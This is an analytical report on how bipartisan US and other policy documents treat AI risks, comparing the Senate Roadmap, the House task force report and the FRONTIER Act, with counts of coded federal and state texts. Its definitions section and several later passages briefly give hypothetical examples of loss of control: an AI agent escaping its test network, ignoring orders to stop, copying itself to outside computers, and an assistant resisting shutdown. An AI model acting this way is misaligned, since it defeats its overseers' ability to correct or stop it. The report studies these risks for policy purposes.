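# Which AI Safety Concerns Survive in Bipartisan and Cross-Party Policy Documents

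## What is a consensus policy document, and what does it mean for a risk to survive in one?

Since 2016, legislators and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have published dozens of reports, strategies and laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Many are consensus documents, meaning that several parties, committees or governments had to accept the wording before publication. They are a useful but selective record of what people with opposed politics will say together about AI. Bias, fraud and privacy come up constantly, while catastrophic risk (the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths) appears in some documents but not in others on the same technology.

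Two bipartisan American texts treat catastrophic risk differently. In December 2024, a US House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published a 273-page report on AI that barely touched on catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called the report "consensus-driven". In 2026, the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Democratic co-sponsors. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from an AI model "evading control" of its developer or user.

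The 2024 report and the 2026 bill both had support from each party, and both were linked to American leadership in AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) presented the report as guidance on "the global race for leadership in AI innovation", and in a statement from his office, Rep. Obernolte promised that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". But the report needed the agreement of twenty-four people whom party leaders had picked, while the bill needed only members who wanted to sign it. Part of the puzzle may therefore come from comparing different kinds of documents.

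### Who has to agree to each kind of document

Legislative reports have no legal force, and only the members of the committee or task force that writes a report must accept its wording, not the whole chamber. On an evenly split panel such as the House task force, neither party can approve a disputed passage without support from the other.

British select committees reach agreement differently. They are standing groups of members of Parliament, often eleven in the House of Commons, who examine a department or a subject. Seats follow party strength in the House, so a government with a majority there normally has one on each committee too. The chair presents a draft, and members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose a change and force a vote, and a simple majority decides it. But by custom members try hard to agree unanimously, because ministers find it awkward to dismiss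 criticism that their own party's members have signed. The committee's formal minutes record any votes on the text, which makes disagreement easier to trace than in a body that publishes only its final report.

Commission reports come from advisory bodies that a legislature or government sets up for one subject, often with outside experts as members. (The European Commission, by contrast, is the executive arm of the European Union.) The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, had fifteen commissioners. Senior members of congressional committees from both parties chose twelve of them, and two cabinet secretaries chose the rest. Commissioners do not have to win elections or pass what they propose, so they can write more freely than legislators about unlikely or distant dangers, though they still have to satisfy one another.

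Executive strategies and orders need agreement from the fewest people. A US president can sign an executive order even if every member of the other party objects, although officials in several agencies will usually have argued over the draft. A British government strategy needs agreement among ministers, who mostly belong to one party. These documents are often not consensus documents, but they are a useful comparison because they show what officials write when no opponent can remove a sentence.

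A bill is only a proposal, which a single legislator can introduce. Sponsors from two parties show that some members of each party accept the wording, which requires much less than agreement between the parties. *US HB9925*, the FRONTIER Act's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists Republican sponsors from California, Indiana and Florida and Democratic sponsors from Massachusetts and California. Bills with such support often fail to advance. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

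To become law, an American bill must pass both chambers in identical words, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a recent law on another subject, shows the sequence. According to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), the Senate replaced the bill's text with its own version on November 19, 2026. The House accepted that version by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, and the president signed it two days later. House members who preferred their own wording had to accept the Senate's or try to reopen negotiations.

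Senators can also hold up a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. They can end the debate through a procedure called cloture, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate usually waits until the second day of session after that, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote to end the debate. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. After the 2024 elections Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party to overcome a filibuster. Some matters, including certain budget bills and nominations, need only a simple majority.

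Whether the practice will last is uncertain. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, described a split among Democrats over changing it as they prepare to take back the majority. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), five approaches are under discussion, but President Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping of them ineffective until 2029. A Senate majority that could pass bills alone would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

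Agreement between a bill's sponsors is little evidence that the people whose consent it needs to become law will support it. In September 2026, as several bipartisan AI bills were gaining attention, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rules that would "smother American innovation" and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

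In the European Union, institutions bargain with each other as much as parties do. The European Commission drafts a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three then meet in closed sessions, known as trilogues, to agree on a common text, which the Parliament and the Council must both approve before it becomes law. Most such votes in the Council need at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. One government cannot block a law under this rule, but a group of large ones can. Several institutions have therefore reviewed any risk that appears in the final text, and their published positions often show which of them added it.

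### Four kinds of harm

Policy documents use the word "risk" for very different things, and a document can be thorough about one while ignoring another.

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to do harm. For example, a man with no training in chemistry might get a chatbot to guide him through making a nerve agent. The system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user's purpose. Much of the official writing on misuse concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer networks.

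Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developers and users, who cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to look for security flaws on a closed test network. Without anyone intending it, the agent might get onto the internet, break into a stranger's servers and keep going after its operators order it to stop. In a September 2026 letter that Solender obtained, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders about roughly this kind of event, "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems.

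Catastrophic risk refers to the size of the harm, whatever its cause. A midwinter attack on a power grid that kills several hundred people is a catastrophe whether a terrorist directed the AI system or the system acted alone. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed materially to the harm by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

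California had already enacted a very similar definition, with the same $1 billion figure and three-part structure, according to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. The California definition covers "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons, while the federal bill covers any assistance that is not publicly available and adds cyber weapons. Both definitions depend on more than the scale of harm. The federal bill, for example, excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military operation that killed thousands.

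Loss of control can also occur without catastrophe. An agent that escapes its test network is out of control even if the only harm it does is to run up a stranger's computing bill. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report, and sets no minimum number of casualties.

Everyday harms affect people individually, in ordinary dealings with employers, banks, shops and public offices. Examples include bias, as when hiring software marks down applicants from women's colleges, and fraud, as when a caller uses AI to clone a grandson's voice and ask for bail money. The fraud is also a form of misuse, but legislators usually group it with bias as a consumer protection issue, and existing agencies have the power to pursue it. This gives everyday harms an advantage in negotiations, because members can call for enforcement of laws they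 already accept.

### Five levels of treatment

If the question is whether a document "addresses" loss of control, a passing phrase is enough for a yes. A five-step scale is stricter. Here is an invented sentence about advanced AI, rewritten for each step.

| Level of treatment | The sentence at that level |
|---|---|
| Absent | "Advanced AI systems will speed up research and raise productivity." |
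| Named | "Advanced AI systems will speed up research and raise productivity, but they carry risks such as bias, fraud and loss of control." |
| Explained | "Advanced AI systems will speed up research, but one that acts on its own could copy itself to outside computers, where its developers could no longer correct it or switch it off." |
| Subject of a recommendation | "Congress should fund tests of whether advanced AI systems can copy themselves to outside computers and escape their developers' control." |
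| Subject of a legal duty | "The developer of an advanced AI system shall test, before release, whether the system can copy itself to outside computers, and shall pay a penalty for failing to do so." |

Some steps are harder to agree to than others. A legislator who thinks loss of control is science fiction can accept the phrase in a list, since nothing follows from it, but has a reason to object once the text includes funding. Companies have a reason to object once it includes fines for them. Counting mention, recommendation and duty equally as survival would treat accepting a phrase as equivalent to accepting a legal duty. A search for the words "loss of control" finds the list in the second row, which commits no one to anything, but misses the legal duty in the last row.

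A document can reach a higher level on the scale without meeting the lower ones. Statutes, for example, seldom explain anything. California's definition includes the words "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" without describing how a model might do that, yet legal duties rest on the definition. It makes sense, then, to record the highest level a document reaches for each risk separately. General language does not count, so a recommendation to "manage the risks of AI" is a recommendation about loss of control only if the surrounding text describes that danger.

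How strongly a document treats a risk has to be recorded separately from the document's legal status. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, follow and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor. That duty is at the top level of the scale, but it binds nobody unless Congress passes the bill.

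A risk can survive in a document only if someone raised it during the process that produced the document. A risk may be missing from a report because members cut it, because a witness raised it and nobody took it up, or because it never came up. Only in the first two cases was it filtered out. Hearings, drafts, recorded votes and opening negotiating positions can help distinguish these cases. Without such records, a risk's absence from the final text is weak evidence about what happened during deliberations.

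### Three possible filters

Three explanations for what drops out are plausible enough to test.

- **Competitiveness framing:** when authors present AI mainly as a contest for economic or military leadership, they leave out dangers whose remedies might slow their own country's companies.
- **Committee structure:** a risk gets a chapter when it falls within some committee's jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which that committee may hold hearings and handle bills, and it goes missing when no committee owns it.
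- **The need for agreement:** negotiators remove whatever one side cannot accept, so the final text keeps only the risks that every side already recognizes or can read in its own way.

These are hypotheses, and they often predict the same omissions. A report on AI leadership that is organized by committee and signed by both parties would meet all three conditions, so if it left out catastrophic risk, readers could not tell which condition was responsible. Documents that lack one of the conditions are more informative. An executive order needs no opposing votes, for example, so if it omits the same risks as a bipartisan report, the need for agreement cannot be the whole explanation. A risk may also be left out for reasons unrelated to these conditions. The drafters may have found the evidence for it too thin to act on, or companies may have lobbied to keep it out.

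## What did the House and Senate reports of 2024 say about catastrophic risk?

In May 2024, seven months before the House task force reported, four senators calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page AI plan that became known as the Senate Roadmap. Two were Democrats, Chuck Schumer of New York (then the majority leader) and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two were Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The Senate Roadmap's opening paragraph gives "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" as one of the reasons for forming the group, in the same sentence as disruption to jobs and to national security.

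The senators also published a list of the people they consulted and a summary of each discussion, which makes it easier than usual to trace how the recommendations treated that threat.

### What the senators heard

After three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, one of them classified, the group held nine AI Insight Forums that autumn. More than 150 experts took part. The senators moderated the forums and wanted the experts to challenge one another, rather than questioning them in turn as members do at an ordinary hearing.

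| Forum | Date (2023) | Names listed | Some of those listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural | September 13 | 31 | Elon Musk; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO, a labor federation |
| Supporting U.S. innovation | October 24 | 21 | The investor Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute |
| Workforce | November 1 | 15 | The economist Daron Acemoglu |
| High-impact uses | November 1 | 16 | The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan |
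| Elections and democracy | November 8 | 18 | Senior state officials from Michigan and Utah |
| Privacy and liability | November 8 | 16 | Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Transparency and copyright | November 29 | 19 | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Safeguarding against AI risks | December 6 | 17 | The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng |
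| National security | December 6 | 21 | Alex Karp of Palantir, a defense software company |

The eighth forum was about catastrophic risk. Bengio and Russell had both warned publicly that people might lose control of advanced AI. Malo Bourgon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Aleksander Madry ran OpenAI's work on severe dangers from its models, and Jared Kaplan had co-founded its rival Anthropic. Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz were well-known critics of warnings about AI catastrophe. The other participants included Rocco Casagrande, who chaired a firm that specialized in biological threats; Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who ran a company that detects faked voices; and Janet Haven, who directed an institute that studies technology's effects on society.

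The senators wrote in their summary that this group "varied substantially" in its concern about catastrophic and existential risks. Some were very optimistic, while others were "quite concerned about the possibilities for AI systems to cause severe harm." Several wanted to keep the focus on current harms, partly because addressing them would build the institutions needed to handle longer-term problems. The group agreed that more research was needed, including standard baselines for assessing risk.

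The summary reports that experts disagreed about the danger but doesn't identify who held which view, so a reader cannot tell whether two of the seventeen were worried or twelve. It also doesn't explain how an AI system might cause severe harm.

The senators recorded much firmer agreement on some other subjects. According to the innovation forum's summary, all the attendees backed a steep rise in federal research spending. They included Tegmark, whose institute had organized an open letter earlier that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the national security forum, participants agreed that it was critical for the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI.

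### What they asked committees to do about risk

The Roadmap's main sections follow the second through ninth forums. The senators had given risk its own forum, so it also got its own section, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks." That section fills less than two pages, compared with more than four for innovation. Length alone does not prove much, since the section on elections is even shorter.

The senators first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards." This is the firmest sentence in the section, but the industry would write the standards, and companies would face no penalty for ignoring them.

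The senators then encouraged the Senate's committees to "consider a resilient risk regime" based on what AI systems can do. Experts at the forums had proposed other ways to decide which systems need rules. One was by technical specifications, such as the amount of computation used in training. Another was by use, so that a system for screening job applicants would face different rules from one for reading X-rays. The choice matters for catastrophic risk because a rule about uses may not apply to a general-purpose model until somebody puts it to a regulated use, whereas testers can check before release whether the model can help design a pathogen. The senators suggested using proxy measures for capabilities that tests cannot yet measure directly.

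The senators chose a framework that could have accommodated catastrophic risk quite well. They also wanted it to protect companies' proprietary information and allow "for continued AI innovation in the U.S." They mention long-term risk only once in the section, when they ask committees to consider a regime that takes account of "short-, medium-, and long-term risks." They don't explain there what a long-term risk might be.

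The section closes with six requests to committees, and their verbs are mild:

- **Support** the development of testing methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.
- **Investigate** what follows from releasing a model openly or keeping it closed.
- **Develop** a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's deployment.
- **Explore** whether companies and the government need a center for sharing information about AI risks.
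- **Consider** the capabilities-based regime.
- **Develop** legislation to advance research on the risks that AI capabilities pose, and to give developers and users the tools to manage them.

Only the last of these calls for a law, which would be about research. The third comes closest to imposing a duty on companies. The senators wrote that its framework would specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation." A committee would have to write the framework and conclude that those circumstances existed, and Congress would then have to pass a statute before any developer was required to do testing.

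The senators wrote just as mildly about some real, everyday harms, so their wording on catastrophic risk does not necessarily mean they found it far-fetched. On bias, they acknowledged only "that some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently. Even on fraud against elderly people and veterans, which both parties oppose, they only asked committees to "explore mechanisms" to deter it.

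The Senate roadmap's section on risk names no bills, but its other sections are more direct. They call for legislation ensuring that existing protections cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material, support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law," and name bills on research computing, small-business loans, workforce data and financial regulation.

Agreement among the four senators probably explains the difference better than agreement among the experts. According to the summary of the privacy forum, only "some participants" spoke in favor of a national privacy standard, yet the senators supported one outright.

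### Thirty-two billion dollars

The Roadmap's most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The innovation forum had discussed a schedule of $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding to close the gap in the meantime.

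The safety priorities for the emergency money include AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that evaluates advanced models. But the senators set no amount for either. Both would have shared the money with semiconductor research, smart cities, election security grants and repairs to NIST's buildings.

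In their research priorities, the senators gave transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security as examples of trustworthy AI. They did not mention the problem of keeping an advanced system correctable, though a scientist working on it might have qualified for a grant under that heading.

### Artificial general intelligence and weapons

The Roadmap comes closest to the "doomsday scenarios" of its first paragraph in the national security section, where it discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can match people across most intellectual work. It notes that there is no agreement on how to define AGI or how to tell when a system has reached it. It therefore encourages committees to work with experts on a better definition, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks," and to develop "an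 appropriate policy framework based on that analysis."

This passage is hard to place on the five-step scale. It contains a serious recommendation, since a committee that carried it out would have had to estimate the danger's probability and size. But neither the passage nor the text around it describes the risks of AGI, so legislators worried about mass unemployment, human extinction or a Chinese breakthrough could all support it. Under the rule that general language does not count, the passage only names catastrophic risk.

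AGI appears in one other place, as something adversaries might build. The senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies monitor foreign work on AGI and wanted legislation to ensure the monitoring continues.

The Roadmap is more specific about weapons. It says AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons" and links it to federal defenses against CBRN threats generally. Its priorities for any emergency funding for defense-related AI include work by the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI makes worse. They also include safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens, although the same item supports further advances in using AI for chemical and biological synthesis. CBRN misuse is the only catastrophic danger for which the Roadmap both names a cause and requests funds.

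Most of the detail concerns foreign governments. The senators referred committees to the advice of two national commissions, particularly on how to stop adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons program. They did not mention a lone attacker using a chatbot. Their strongest language about AI itself also concerned adversaries. They asked committees to work out when a system would pose "such a grave risk to national security," if an adversary acquired it, that the government should classify it. They suggested modeling the classification on Restricted Data, the legal category that protects nuclear weapons designs.

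The senators wrote less about autonomous weapons. They recognized the Defense Department's openness about its policy on "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems" and encouraged committees to assess whether to write parts of that policy into law or to require notice when the department develops or deploys such weapons. They did not say whether AI should have any part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

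Two other omissions look odd from late 2026. The senators never described AI-assisted hacking as a risk, and they encouraged legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities." They also never mentioned loss of control. The word "control" in the document refers only to export controls or a military command system. The closest they came was suggesting that committees evaluate whether some high-impact tasks need a "human in the loop," and remarking that the varying autonomy of AI products makes legal liability hard to assign.

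The omission of loss of control is more significant than most omissions in such documents because Bengio, Russell and Bourgon attended the risk forum. They are unlikely to have discussed long-term risk without mentioning the danger for which they were best known. If any of them did mention it, the senators heard about loss of control and chose not to write about it, except perhaps under the word "doomsday."

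### What the House task force published

The House report came out on December 17, 2024, six weeks after Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. It went to the two party leaders who had set up the task force. Speaker Mike Johnson said its purpose was "to ensure America continues leading in this strategic arena," according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

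The House Task Force report is much larger than the Senate Roadmap. It has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The members first commit to seven principles: identify whether an AI issue is really new, promote innovation, protect people against risks and harms, equip the government to use AI, rely on regulators in each sector, proceed step by step, and keep humans at the center of policy.

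None of these principles excludes catastrophic risk, and the one about novelty could have led to a discussion of it. The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan Washington group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the members' acknowledgement that AI's new capabilities have created some unprecedented risks. The principle about sectors makes such a discussion less likely. It works well for dangers from products that already have a regulator, such as diagnostic tools under the Food and Drug Administration or lending models under the banking agencies, but a model that might copy itself to outside computers has no obvious regulator.

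The chapters cover government use of AI, preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services. No chapter is about dangers from the most capable models. The members consulted the House's standing committees, and many of the chapter subjects match a committee's jurisdiction.

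Frontier-model risk is missing from both the report's chapters and its appendix of 15 areas for future exploration. The members may have left it out of the chapters because they ran out of time, but they also did not list it as a subject for Congress to return to.

Lack of contact with worried experts is not a good explanation. Another appendix lists the task force's events and shows that Tegmark, Altman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended roundtables. All three had also taken part in the Senate's forums, and Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, attendance lists do not record what people discussed, and Altman may have talked about something else, such as electricity supply. The evidence that someone raised catastrophic risk is therefore weaker for the House than for the Senate,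 which held a forum on it.

### One word in 273 pages

When the report was released, the Center for AI Policy praised its support for AI standards, evaluations and research, but expressed "serious reservations" about what the Center called the neglect of catastrophic risks. The Center counted one use of the word "catastrophic" in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote.

A word count is a poor test of what a document covers. The Senate Roadmap, like the House report, contains "catastrophic" exactly once, in the summary of the eighth forum at the back. The two documents look equal by that count, but the Roadmap also asks committees to estimate the dangers of AGI and requests money to deal with AI-enhanced CBRN threats.

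The center's other two objections are about substance. One is that the House report does not discuss the risk of "advanced AI agents escaping human control." The Senate Roadmap has a reputation for taking distant risks more seriously, but it does not deal with loss of control either, so neither chamber's main bipartisan document on AI in 2024 covered that risk.

The other objection, from the Center for AI Policy, was that the House members discussed CBRN weapons but implicitly assumed AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states effectively in building them. "Never" probably overstates the members' position. In the chapter on open and closed systems, the task force considered whether the government should restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. The members asked about marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with a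 search engine or a textbook. They found little evidence at the time for restrictions, but allowed that more powerful open systems might later need a different approach.

That judgment rests on the evidence of 2024 and allows that the danger could arise later. The center still has a point about its practical effect. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for models already in use, but it is little help in judging the next one, and a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copies. A legislature that waits for evidence of added danger may get it only after the model is out. But the center was not a neutral reader, because it wanted Congress to create a new federal agency for frontier AI, and a report that relied on existing regulators was bound to disappoint it.

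The House and Senate texts are similar on autonomous weapons. The House members recommended that Congress continue its oversight of the Defense Department's policy, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Autonomy in weapons differs from loss of control as defined here, because a drone that picks its own target as its designers intended is still under its operators' control, however objectionable the strike. An example of loss of control would be an office assistant that resists shutdown. Members could therefore discuss autonomous weapons at length without addressing the possibility that a general-purpose model might escape its developer's control.

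The two documents may differ partly because of how many people had to agree on each. Four senators who had chosen to work together wrote the Roadmap, while the House report came from twenty-four appointed members. The senators also planned a forum on long-term risk before they drafted anything, which gave them a heading for the subject.

The table below gives the highest level of treatment each risk reached. The House entries for catastrophic risk and loss of control rely on the center's reading. The House entry for CBRN misuse is a minimum, because House members discussed the danger and also supported work on AI evaluations, which might cover it. Neither document had legal force, so neither could reach the top level for any risk.

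| Risk | Senate Roadmap (May 2024) | House report (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in general | Named | Named, in one footnote |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent |
| CBRN misuse | Subject of a recommendation | At least explained |
| Autonomous weapons | Subject of a recommendation | Subject of a recommendation |
| Bias and discrimination | Subject of a recommendation | Subject of a recommendation |
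| Fraud and deepfakes | Subject of a recommendation | Subject of a recommendation |
| Loss of privacy | Subject of a recommendation | Subject of a recommendation |

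## Which risks appear most often when many policy documents are counted?

Neither of Congress's main bipartisan AI reports of 2024 addressed loss of control. Researchers have coded hundreds of policy texts, and their counts suggest that this omission was typical. Federal documents mention weapons and dangerous AI capabilities more often than discrimination, but few consider that an AI system might pursue goals its designers never intended.

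### How often each risk comes up

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count of federal texts, with 684 documents from the AGORA archive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains the archive, which contains laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers about AI. Each document's last major activity, such as its introduction or passage, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

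For a project at MIT, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every document from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk. A 1 meant no mention, and a 2 meant a brief mention with no specific remedy. A 3, or "good coverage," meant a clear description of measures against the risk, usually at least a paragraph long. In the project's pilot, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Hung and colleagues do not report how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people.

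The 24 kinds of risk come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalog of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) applied the same list to reports by state AI committees. They found committees in 31 states and published reports from 18, mostly dated 2023 to 2025. One researcher matched the risks in each report to the list and discussed some cases with the others, so this study has no agreement rate either. They counted every explicit mention of a risk, however brief.

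| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Federal documents with good coverage | State reports that mention it (of 18) | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 | 3 | 37% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 8 | 59% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 | 8 | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 2 | 25% |
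| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 | 3 | 57% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 11 | 63% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 | 0 | 48% |

The first row covers attacks on AI systems, such as a hacker extracting private data that a model has memorized. The fifth row includes the use of AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons development and self-copying, whether a malicious user or the system itself causes the harm. A document can count in several rows.

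In the federal documents, discrimination ranks below both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so these texts do not avoid large-scale dangers. Discrimination ranks lower partly because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, such as a civil rights statute that also applies to hiring software. In the state reports the order is reversed, with eleven mentioning discrimination and three mentioning weapons or cyberattacks. States have no foreign intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons, and many of the committees were studying how to use AI in their own agencies, where bias in a benefits system is a more immediate concern than chemical weapons.

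AI with conflicting goals ranks near the bottom in both samples. It is the closest of the 24 categories to loss of control, but it covers systems that act against ethical standards as well as ones that seek power or copy themselves. Some of the 38 federal documents may therefore not mention losing control of a system.

The 6 percent figure makes the neglect of runaway AI look worse than it is. The federal sample includes a law on training government purchasing staff in AI and one on flood forecasting, neither of which would be expected to discuss that risk. A fairer measure would count only documents broad enough to have a reason to discuss it.

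The state reports come closer to that, since most of them survey AI's benefits and risks in general, but there are only 18. Even if state committees mentioned conflicting goals as often as federal documents do, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 18 reports mentioned them. The gap with the research literature is much larger, since 48 percent of the research documents mention conflicting goals and none of the state reports do. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because the repository's compilers chose research documents that set out to classify AI risks. A state task force might instead be asked how the state should use chatbots.

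Risks from AI agents interacting with one another are rarer still in the federal sample. Nine documents mention them, and one gives them good coverage. The Hawley–Blumenthal letter about rogue agent swarms came eight months after the sample ended.

### From mention to duty

Federal documents usually mention a risk without saying much about how to address it. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it give it good coverage. The House task force report was typical. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the report "often spoke in broad generalities."

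Some risks get more detail than others once drafters raise them. About 43 percent of the documents that mention weapons and cyberattacks give them good coverage, the same share as for discrimination. For AI with conflicting goals, the share is 26 percent, or ten documents in six years.

On the five-step scale, a score of 2 corresponds roughly to "named" or "explained," and a score of 3 to either a recommendation or a legal duty, which the scoring doesn't distinguish. The sample also counts enacted laws and bills that never became law equally, so the ten documents may include bills that only a single senator agreed to.

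Enacted laws are a better guide to which concerns survive, because both chambers had to pass them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the annual defense authorization acts. AGORA treats each AI section of a long law as a separate document, so a single defense act can add dozens to the count. Human annotators tagged the texts using standardized procedures, which are described in *Introducing AGORA*.

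The most common risk tags in these laws were security, reliability and safety, in that order. But the Emerging Technology Observatory found that Congress mostly ordered studies and assessments, funded research and training, and told agencies to hold consultations or write further policies. Very few provisions set performance requirements for AI systems. Security may rank first partly because defense bills pass every year, and the provisions that address it usually order a study or a plan.

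An older comparison, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), covers eight official policies from three governments: two European Union laws, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations. The researchers read these line by line and also read 16 company policies. They deliberately sorted the risks by hand rather than with language models, but their description of the method gives no rate of agreement between coders. They found 23 categories of risk in the EU laws and 23 in the Chinese regulations. For the American order, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another.

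The researchers then counted only the risks for which the EU's AI Act imposes mandatory requirements, and the European total fell from 23 to 7. Much of the rest came from recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law's purpose. The drop shows that policy documents can mention many more risks than they require anyone to address, but it is somewhat exaggerated because the first count included the EU's data protection law, which is also binding, and the second left it out.

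All three governments named "autonomous unsafe operation of systems," which in this scheme means putting AI in charge of something, such as a piece of infrastructure, without a person supervising. This is a different problem from a model evading its developer, although the name sounds like loss of control. The researchers built their categories from the policies themselves, so a danger that no government or company had named could not show up as a gap.

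### Differences between parties and chambers

The absence of severe risk from joint documents would be easier to explain if one party wrote most of the texts about it. The available studies offer only hints. Grossmann (2025), in *Making AI policy*, interviewed Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, who studied 204 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024 for the article "When AI Meets AI." Democrats sponsored about 70 percent of them.

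Ha used a topic model, a program that sorts texts into piles according to which words occur together. Ha set the number of piles at five and named them:

- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
- data governance
- healthcare

Ha then measured each bill's tone with lists of positive and negative words. Democrats leaned toward subjects such as education and public welfare, while Republicans leaned toward national security, defense and reducing risk. Democratic bills were more positive about AI overall, and Senate bills were more cautious than House bills.

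None of the five topics is catastrophic risk, but that is weak evidence that the bills neglect it. When 204 bills are sorted into only five topics, a subject that only a handful address would not get its own. Ha also worked from summaries of 50 to 100 words, which could easily omit a testing requirement deep in a bill. The tone scores can mislead too, since a bill to fund AI that detects new pathogens would use many words like "outbreak" and "attack" and might score as hostile to AI even though its sponsor wanted more of it. Ha acknowledged most of these limits, including that naming the topics was a matter of judgment.

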